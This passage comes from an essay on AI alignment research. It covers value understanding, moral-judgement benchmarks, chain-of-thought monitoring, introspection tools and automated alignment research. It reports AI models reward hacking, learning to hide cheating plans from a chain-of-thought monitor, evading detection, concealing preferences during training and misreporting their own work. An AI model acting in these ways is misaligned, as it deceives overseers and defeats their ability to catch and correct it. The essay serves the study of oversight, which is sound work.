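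Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the complexity of wishes matters because programmers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into its predictions. In his view, better predictions help about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misread him, since he had said nothing about superintelligence failing to understand.

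They never settled who had meant what, but they agreed more about timing. Barnett quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, an AI would have understood people only when it was almost too late to use that understanding. Instead, language models understood ordinary requests while they were still weak enough to correct. Barnett seems right that this is good news, though how good depends on whether anyone can use that early understanding to make a powerful AI safe.

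One critic in the discussion pointed out that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, yet nobody thinks telephones have solved part of the alignment problem. A defender of Barnett replied that a stranger would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the context, while a language model built into the AI could use all of the AI's knowledge. This is a fair answer about competence, but if the rest of the AI were searching for ways to get a high rating, it might find outcomes that the language model wrongly rated as good.

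Yudkowsky also doubted that any sensible plan would put a model's predictions of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather the AI valued things like low impact and "corrigibility" (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). He said these values are missing from the training data because people don't have them. Someone replied that people do write about these values, so a language model can learn the concepts.

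The most useful part of the discussion was about why getting an AI to adopt human values should be harder than getting it to understand them. Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, and its failures will expose the fault. But caring less about human welfare needn't make it worse at chemistry. A commenter, 1a3orn, objected that training bites back against whatever developers choose to penalise. If half the training examples reward decent behavior, training corrects bad preferences as surely as it corrects false beliefs, and the corrections become finer as it goes on.

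Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that developers are training to maximize the number of diamonds in the universe. Suppose it wants to calculate the digits of pi, but believes it can calculate more of them later if it makes diamonds for now. It behaves exactly like an AI that wants diamonds, so training has nothing to correct, just as there was nothing to correct in the fraudster's behavior during his years of prompt payments.

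Both arguments seem sound for different cases. Training can correct a bad preference only if it affects behavior during training. Such corrections help explain why language models mostly do what users intend. Nobody in the discussion had a way to tell how often training produces hidden preferences, and one commenter asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Vojta Kovařík, who otherwise sided with MIRI, thought that current models do care about people's preferences and that the problem is to make powerful ones care robustly. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could build models that users couldn't trick into ignoring their guardrails, without relying on extra filters.

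### What tests of moral judgement measure

Barnett relied mostly on GPT-4's common sense, but researchers have also measured how well language models match human moral judgement. An early standard test was ETHICS, a dataset released in 2020. In its five parts, models judge whether an action is wrong, whether an excuse for not doing a duty is reasonable, whether someone's expectation of fair treatment is reasonable, which of two outcomes is better, and whether a person shows a certain character trait. The usual score is the share of a model's answers that match the human ones.

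In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new answers to 100 items from each part. Three people judged each item, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with those of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88 to 89% of items. The human judges agreed with one another about 88% of the time, so there may be little room to improve on short cases like these. The scenarios had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Gemma, one of the smaller models, rose from 79% to 86% when its size roughly doubled, and it is hard to separate moral understanding from general capability on tests of this kind.

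The researchers also asked people and models for their reasons. For the cases about wrong actions, respondents could choose from ten principles, including harm, honesty, justice and respect. If a person chose harm and justice and a model chose harm and respect, they shared one of the three principles chosen, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap between a person and a model was 0.35, not much lower than the 0.42 between two people. Models from the leading companies overlapped with each other much more, at 0.69. These models seem to explain their verdicts in a common style that people don't share.

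Reasons matter because two judges who agree on familiar cases for different reasons may disagree on a new one. But Machidon and colleagues caution that the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its answer. Better reasons also wouldn't distinguish the two financial advisers, since the fraudster could explain what is wrong with fraud as well as anyone.

Results on short cases with a clear majority verdict also reveal little about how models handle disputed ones. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied disputed cases in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote the posts and kept only those a language model no longer recognised as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each. They then asked each model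 about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed, and did worse as people became more divided. In the most divided cases, the average gap for OpenAI's models was about 0.34, equivalent to 55% of people calling an action acceptable while the model does so 89% of the time. The models also appealed to fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of those they mentioned, compared with 35% for people. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and less than 6% of people's.

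Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) covers 25 models. When people were evenly split between two actions, many models chose the same action almost every time, a gap of nearly 50 percentage points, the largest possible. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study on choosing transplant patients, models often agreed with most people in clear cases but differed sharply from them when the trade-offs were contested.

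These results don't quite measure value understanding, because the researchers asked the models for verdicts, not for predictions of how people would divide. A doctor might know that her colleagues are split on a transplant case and still give the same opinion every time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* defends the comparison by arguing that many people may consult a single system, so it matters whether its answers hide a real disagreement. That is a good reason to worry about how companies use such models, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't predict the disagreement. Russo and colleagues improved the match with human judgements by 64% just by prompting models with values that people often raise on the topic, so at least part of the gap isn't a fixed limit on what the models can do.

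A laboratory trying to improve a model's understanding of human values would therefore gain little from training it further on ordinary value judgments. It might gain more by training the model to identify when people disagree and by how much.

### What people would endorse on reflection

Opinion surveys can't give the correct answer when people would change their minds after learning more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky would say his "volition" is box B, since he would have asked for it if he had known the facts.

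Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to the whole of humanity. It is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. An AI following CEV would act only where these improved wishes agree. It would consider how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%.

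Yudkowsky named three things that make this kind of prediction less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability, for example when a person's wishes depend on choices she hasn't made yet. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to see the point of some other conclusions and might never understand the most remote ones. CEV would need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them out of one.

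An AI might have to be superintelligent to work out human values in full, as Hibbard pointed out about Yudkowsky's earlier definition of Friendliness. If so, no early AI could finish that work before becoming generally capable. Researchers could still test predictions about small changes in a person's views. They might ask a model what a person will think after hearing the best arguments on both sides of an issue, let the person hear them, and compare the person's view with the prediction.

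An early AI could follow one part of the plan without solving the rest. Yudkowsky wrote that if people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, a young AI should set the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down safely, rather than guess. To do this, the AI must recognise when people's wishes are unclear and act on that. A model fails to do this if it gives the same confident answer every time to questions that divide people evenly.

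Avoiding disaster may not require anything as ambitious as CEV. Barnett quotes Yudkowsky's later statement that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he isn't talking about perfect agreement with human values, only about a powerful AI that doesn't kill everyone. But a good long-term future might require more. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, wrote that it seems to depend on answering many philosophical questions that people find hard, and he knew of only five ways this might go right:

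- People solve the important problems themselves and program the answers into the AI.
- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- The AI learns to do philosophy from people, or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress for a while after AI arrives, and people spend thousands or even millions of years thinking.
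- AIs stay obedient to their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right and stay safe until they have done so.

Dai thought each of these was likely to go wrong somewhere, given competition and the difficulty of getting everyone to cooperate. He also worried that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy. Developers will spend more on technical ability because customers will pay more for it, and the most obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning seemed riskier to him than leaving the work to people. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a more recent interview with Dai, asks whether the wisdom of the leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

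Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Dai's 2019 post that people are already much better at technology than at philosophy, so the question is whether AI would widen that gap. He thought it might even narrow it, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and an AI might have more room to improve on them, but he called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. He also expected that an AI that accepted correction could help cautious overseers with the hard questions. Dai objected that working out how to do philosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that was bad at philosophy wouldn't help much. Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a fairly good future needs all these answers. Dai agreed there was a significant chance it doesn't, but didn't want to rely on luck.

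If Dai is right about the incentives, an early AI's ability to reason about values deserves deliberate effort, because the market won't supply enough of it. However, it is hard to know whether the effort has worked. Dai wanted AIs to be able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, but their overseers can't always do this themselves, so the overseers might reward an AI for persuading them and believe it was getting wiser.

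### The case against teaching AI about people

A similar worry led Kumar and Garrabrant to question whether AI should learn about people at all. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they called for more research on AI that can be useful without modelling people's preferences, approval or behavior.

One example is an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. Engineers test it on imaginary cities, and its designs look sensible and come with good arguments. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what engineers approve of, the design may look good because the AI has learned what they like to see. Similarly, a student who practises on past papers can get a high mark without knowing the subject well. Overseers check an AI using human judgement, so the more the AI knows about that judgement, the less independent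 the check becomes.

They also argued that an AI's knowledge of people makes mistakes more dangerous. Programmers might accidentally reverse a plus or minus sign in an AI's goal, so that it minimizes what it should maximize. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences might work to frustrate them. An AI that intends to deceive its overseers will do it better if it can predict what they will overlook. And if an AI correctly cares about people's welfare, a hostile group could pressure it by threatening those people. Kumar and Garrabrant added that a very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

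They acknowledged that their alternative has its own difficulties. A system that knows nothing about people may not be much use to them, since somebody has to turn what people want into a precise task that never mentions people. Even a transport problem contains information about passengers. Human oversight also teaches an AI about humans, because an AI that people regularly correct will tend to learn what satisfies them. Keeping the AI ignorant would mean giving up much of that correction, which the proposal relies on in an early AI.

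Language models have made the strictest version of this advice impractical for most developers. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI would be less likely to learn about people if it trained in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video, but the leading models learn from vast amounts of human writing. They also thought developers should decide early whether to model people, and then either do it very well or not at all. If it is too late for "not at all", their reasoning gives some support to improving value understanding, because a poor model of people carries many of the same dangers as a good one and is less useful.

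The risks still depend on what the model learns. Learning that people are divided about a transplant case helps it decide when to ask and is of little use for deception. It could deceive an overseer much more easily if it learned which arguments that overseer finds convincing. Ordinary training on human approval may teach it both, since a reply can win approval by being right or by suiting the person who rates it. Developers could make their audits more independent by keeping the details out of the training data and using auditors whose ratings never train the model. However, a model trained on most of the internet will already have learned a good deal about how auditors think.

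## Making an AI legible to its overseers

The fraudulent financial adviser could pass any exam on what his clients want, but an audit would be harder for him to pass. An auditor can check the sums in his statements, read his working notes, ask him why he moved the money, and compare his story with the bank's records. Overseers hope to examine an AI in the same four ways, and each depends on a different kind of self-transparency.

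- People can check the AI's answers. To show this, overseers need a checker who accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, even when someone has designed the wrong ones to fool them.
- The chain of thought reflects the AI's real reasons. Overseers can plant something that changes the answer, such as a hint, and see whether the written reasoning mentions it.
- The AI reports accurately on its own states and tendencies. Overseers can alter a state inside the network, or measure a tendency over many trials, and compare the report with what they know.
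- Outside tools can read the AI's internal workings. Researchers can train a secret goal into a model and see whether the tools find it, and whether they also "find" goals that aren't there.

An AI can have one of these without the others. For instance, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. Making an AI more capable also affects them differently, so putting transparency first would require different work for each.

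### Answers that people can check

A model rewarded only for correct answers may stop writing solutions that people can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) reports this in a model from the GPT-4 family trained on school mathematics. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained version.

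The remedy was a game between a large model that writes solutions (the "prover") and a much smaller one that judges them (the "verifier"). The verifier had used roughly a thousandth as much computing power in pretraining. The game goes in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and the researchers train the verifier to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover in two roles. When it is "helpful", it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. When it is "sneaky", it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
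3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin another round. A trick that fooled the last verifier is now less likely to work.
4. They stop when the sneaky prover can no longer find wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

Each solution's reward depends on how its score compares with the scores of other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores them 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average is 2, so their relative scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3. A solution above the average earns its relative score if it is correct and loses that amount if it is wrong. All other solutions get −1. If the best-rated solution is correct and the next one is wrong, they get 3 and −1. A sneaky prover would get −3 and 1 for the same two solutions. The helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing.

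In theory, with perfect play, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them ("completeness"). The verifier also rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write ("soundness"). Real networks only approximate these properties. Still, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on, even though no people took part in the training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as at the start, and many more of them were correct.

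But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the figures as 60% accuracy with the tax and 80% without it.

Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss by dividing the work. They first trained a "solver" only to get the right answer, then a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, keeping the same answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover trained to be both correct and checkable got 22.3% right, though Kim and Lee say this may be partly because it had no chance to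 reason before writing its proof. They used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

If this works for large models, it weakens the case for putting checkable answers first, because developers could build a capable solver and add the translator afterwards. However, the translator's proof only has to support the solver's answer, not match how the solver reached it. That is good enough for arithmetic, where only the correctness of the answer matters, but it is less reassuring when an AI recommends a design for its own successor and its reasons matter too.

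Both experiments also relied on problems with known answers, which the "fuzzy" parts of alignment research don't have, and assumed a competent checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying models' outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker is right. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything. This is some reason to start making AI legible while people and AI are still fairly close in ability, though nobody knows how human checkers would compare with the verifiers in that experiment.

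### Reading the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought is useful to overseers. The stronger one is that models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks in which information passes through the layers in one direction. A late layer can only send a result back to an early one if the model writes it down and then reads it, much as people use paper for long multiplication. Because the models learned from human writing, they mostly write these notes in ordinary language, so overseers got readable chains of thought with almost no extra work.

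On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasons even though it doesn't need to. Because this is only a habit, it is a less reliable safeguard, but it has already been useful. Models exploiting a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a monitor, usually another language model, can watch for such remarks.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which they penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat on programming tasks in its reasoning. The model learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Before the penalty, the monitor had been reliable partly because its findings did not affect training.

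Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which developers could lose this access to a model's reasoning:

- They use much more reinforcement learning that rewards only results. Nothing then keeps the reasoning in readable English, and it may drift into something else.
- They train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive.
- They train the final answers to please people. The same network writes both the answers and the reasoning, so this can change the reasoning too.
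- They adopt designs that let a model think for many steps without writing anything.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar warning about technical and commercial pressures in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Korbak and colleagues accept, however, that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability to train a model's reasoning, because that training might make the model behave much better.

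Researchers measure monitorability by having a monitor answer a question about what a model did, such as whether a planted hint influenced the model's answer. OpenAI's score is essentially the share of cases the monitor flags when the behavior occurred, multiplied by the share it clears when the behavior didn't occur. A monitor that flags 80% of the first group and clears 90% of the second scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

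OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes escaped detection when testers instructed it to. However, its results on alignment tests had improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways of auditing models beyond reading their chains of thought.

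OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the fall to shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When both models wrote equally long chains, most of the gap closed, but a gap remained in a few tests, including one about health questions and a patient's opinion. There, the testers' change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. The coffee-bean riddle could test for the same failure.

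*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer). Astra seems to have lost mainly coverage, which is harder for an overseer to notice than a loss of legibility, because a short chain of thought can be clear even when it leaves out some of the reasoning.

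Astra was also much better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI told the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of similar moderate length, Astra followed the rule 61% of the time and Sol 16%. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a hard task inside innocent-looking text. This fits Korbak and colleagues' view that the chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task.

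These results come from one company's own tests, and it isn't clear why Astra needed to write less. It reportedly used a "looped" transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing each word, so more of the thinking can happen without text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

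Early evidence on such designs is mixed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small looped models with four, six and eight loops. More loops made the reasoning harder to monitor on one of six groups of tasks, when the models were told to conceal things, and made little difference on the other five. When the monitor had access only to the models' actions, its score on a task about legal judgments fell from 93% to 32% for the smaller model but rose from 96% to 99% for the larger one. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a model that refines a whole passage of text at once. That model was about as easy to monitor as its ordinary counterpart, although it wrote shorter chains of thought.

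Lost monitorability may also be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues this using models trained to compress their reasoning or trained under pressure from a monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three training methods for raising monitorability, in models much smaller than Astra. If such methods work on the largest models, a company that has damaged its model's chain of thought could repair it later, and the order of the work would matter less.

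### What an AI can report about itself

Overseers can also ask an AI about itself. But models are trained on a great deal of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can convincingly describe an inner state whether or not they have it. To address this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known state into the network and asked the model about it.

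He worked with activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. To find the pattern for a concept such as "dust", he asked a Claude model to talk about dust, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its network, and while adding the dust pattern to its activations, he asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before it wrote the word "dust", and then identify the thought as dust. Otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

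With the injection at the best strength and in the best layer, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to notice one. Lindsey also checked whether the injections just made the models more likely to say yes, and found that the same patterns produced no extra yes answers to unrelated questions.

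Success on one trial in five shows that the ability exists, but overseers couldn't rely on it. The states were also unnatural and very simple. An overseer cares more about whether a model has a goal it hasn't mentioned than whether it is thinking about dust. Lindsey cites earlier studies in which models could, to some extent, predict their own behavior and identify tendencies they had picked up in training, which is closer to what overseers need.

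A model may also conceal a fault it knows about. According to VentureBeat, reinforcement learning usually rewards a mix of qualities, including correctness, style and safety, which can lead a model to misreport what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to admit when they have broken an instruction or taken a shortcut. The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*.

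Confession only works if the model isn't penalized for it. If a laboratory marks down an answer whenever the model admits to a shortcut, the model will learn to admit less, just as Baker's penalties taught a model to hide its plans. The laboratory has to reward the honesty of the confession separately from the quality of the answer. It can still use what the model confesses to fix the test or the instructions.

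### An AI that is honest and wrong

Suppose a bank uses an AI to assess loan applications, and an overseer asks whether applicants' postcodes affect its decisions. The AI honestly answers that, as far as it can tell, they don't. But it has learned from old decisions to give slightly lower scores to people from certain districts. Neither confession training nor a perfect lie detector would reveal this, because the AI isn't aware of it. The overseer can discover the fault by submitting the same applications with different postcodes.

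Lindsey produced a small version of this in an experiment. He put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as something it had meant to say. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it intended a word. Here it reached the wrong answer because he had tampered with those activations.

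Some of the models' failures were more obvious. After an injection of "ocean", one model said that it detected no injected thought, but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

So an AI's reports have to be accurate as well as honest, and overseers can't train for accuracy unless they know the right answer in at least some cases. They can plant a state, as Lindsey did, or measure a tendency over thousands of trials and reward the AI for predicting the result. It is uncertain whether accuracy about these would extend to a goal that nobody has planted or measured. An honest but mistaken AI could be more dangerous than a dishonest one if overseers stop checking its reports once they are satisfied that it doesn't lie. Premise 2 depends on transparency exposing faults, but in the bank's case the AI's own account would lead overseers away from one.

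### How capability affects the order

Some forms of self-report seem to improve with general capability. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best. If this is a general trend, a laboratory that tried to perfect self-report before raising capability would be working with a model too weak to report much about itself.

However, the evidence for a trend is thin because it rests on two closely related models. Among the others, capability made little difference. Training after pretraining also mattered. None of the base models Lindsey tested did better than chance, since they claimed to notice injected thoughts about as often when he hadn't injected any as when he had. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better than the public versions built on the same base model, while others reported many thoughts that weren't there. Developers can therefore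 bring out some of this ability, or weaken it, without making the underlying model more capable.

A model's reasoning can become less readable as training for results intensifies. Kirchner and colleagues saw their model's solutions become unintelligible as they kept rewarding correct answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another suspected cause. Greater capability also contributes, because a model that can do more of its thinking without writing needs the text for fewer tasks. Astra appears to be an example, though its architecture or some other change may explain part of the decline.

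An early AI therefore starts with fairly readable reasoning, but later training can make it less readable. A laboratory could spend a year improving its model's chain of thought and lose the benefit in the next round of reinforcement learning. Limits on how developers raise capability protect this kind of transparency. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability drops during training, and that they weigh any loss of monitorability before adopting a new design. OpenAI says it won't accept a loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behavior carries over to new situations.

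Such rules fit the lead reading of the proposal much better than the strict reading. At every step, developers would check that overseers can still read the new model or have a substitute for what they can no longer read. This would cost them money each time, because a model that writes less is cheaper to run.

### Checking the reports from outside

Lindsey raises the possibility that an AI that knows itself well might also be better at deceiving people, and one of his experiments suggests how. He asked models to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, and found the pattern for aquariums in their activations. When he told them not to think about aquariums, the pattern was weaker but still stronger than usual. Models evidently have some control over their internal states, and a model that knew which states would reveal its deception might learn to suppress them.

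The usual reply is that overseers don't have to rely on what an AI says, because they can inspect the network with their own tools. Several recent tools produce their findings in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests in which auditors look for something hidden in a model.

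*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain, so the researchers can train both networks without knowing the correct description in advance. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model with a deliberately trained fault. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the fault.

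This is a better answer to deception than asking the AI to be honest, but the tools make mistakes. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the autoencoders, warns that their descriptions can contain false claims even when the reconstruction is good, so auditors need to confirm them by other methods. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer from that text while appearing to have read the model's thoughts.

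An oracle can also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that can no longer report a particular concept after further training, and distinguishes this from cases where the activations lack the concept. An overseer who asked such an oracle about the concept would get a sincere but mistaken denial, much like the bank's answer about postcodes.

The tools would be much less useful if developers trained models to look harmless when examined with them. The blog post raises this worry about rewarding models for innocent-looking descriptions, and Baker and colleagues warned about the same mistake with the chain of thought. A laboratory would need to keep at least some of its tools entirely out of training.

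Of the four kinds of self-transparency, readable internals may most deserve early effort. Researchers can plant secrets in a weak model at little risk and, because they know the secrets, test which tools reliably reveal them. This doesn't require making the model more capable. However, a tool that works on a weak model may not work on a strong one. Oracles may keep up with stronger models because each is a modified copy of the model it reads, but for the same reason, an oracle may share the faults that overseers are using it to find.

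## Using AI to do alignment research

Under Premise 2, an early AI's own research would also help repair the faults that overseers find. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which OpenAI published before it released ChatGPT, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed building an AI that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and then having it help align its successors.

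### The case for a narrower AI

Their argument runs roughly like this.

1. A method of alignment that keeps working however capable AI becomes is probably very hard to find.
2. Nobody has to find it straight away. An AI that matches people at alignment research could help to align a somewhat better AI, which could help with the next one.
3. Matching people takes human-level ability only in the relevant fields. A "narrower" system like this should be easier to align than a general-purpose one, or one much smarter than people.
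4. People can check alignment research much more easily than they can produce it, especially if AI helps them check.
5. So developers should build the narrower system first, and human researchers should gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it.

They had a little evidence for step 4 from a model they had trained to write critical comments on summaries. People who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average, even in summaries that other people had written to be plausible but wrong. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike made the same point about checking. By then OpenAI had chosen him to co-lead its Superalignment team and promised the team a fifth of its computing power.

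In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) defends the plan at greater length, as part of a wider project he calls "AI for AI safety". He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" for an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product worth releasing.) Carlsmith argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also work out how to build an alignment MVP, because that is no harder. If they couldn't align a superintelligence by themselves, they might still manage it with an MVP's help.

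Carlsmith admits that building a helper isn't always an efficient way to do a job, such as folding the laundry. It makes sense when the job is hard to do alone, the helper would make a big difference, and building the helper is much easier than doing the job. He thinks alignment is plausibly like this. He also thinks there may be no time to do it any other way, because AI labour could speed up capability research enormously while safety research still depended on a small number of slow humans.

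Step 3 looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Leike and his co-authors pointed out then that language models weren't independent agents and wouldn't need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research. But the AI researchers in the 2026 experiments are general-purpose models that plan their own work, write and run code, and in at least one case search the web. They are narrower than a superintelligence but no narrower than the other AI systems of their time. The remaining argument for step 3 is that an AI about as able as people should be easier to align than one far beyond them, which is plausible but doesn't make the AI narrow.

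### Ten faults that a test can measure

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the weak-supervisor experiment in which Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers. According to Anthropic, the agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent time. The agents trained models that were tiny by current standards, and they had a single score to improve.

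In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended this approach to ten common faults. For each fault, they chose a small, publicly available model that showed it clearly.

1. Four AI "librarians" searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known remedies.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. Each one read the survey and the scores so far, chose a method, and wrote it up as a short paper before it had any results.
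3. An AI monitor read the agent's code. It rejected methods that used test questions, or that trained the faulty model on answers from a stronger one. Another monitor checked that the code did what the paper described.
4. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it.
6. The agents went back to step 2 and continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

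Between three and five benchmarks (standard tests with their own questions and marking rules) measured each fault. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and the optimum is always 1. Suppose a fault has three benchmarks, and training raises the model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 on the first, from 0.5 to 0.9 on the second and from 0.2 to 0.36 on the third. The model has then closed 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 of the gap between baseline and optimum on the first, 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on the second and 0.16/0.8 = 0.2 on the third.

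The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Here the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.08, or about 0.43, and the ordinary average is 0.5. If the model had not improved at all on the third benchmark, the ordinary average would still have been 0.43, but the geometric mean would have been zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

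Chen and colleagues added two safeguards. They held out one benchmark for each fault without telling the agents about it. They also tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at one of these. Passing this second check is fairly weak evidence of separability, since a model could lose ten points on a test and still pass.

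Chen and colleagues report how much of the gap the best method closed for each fault:

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
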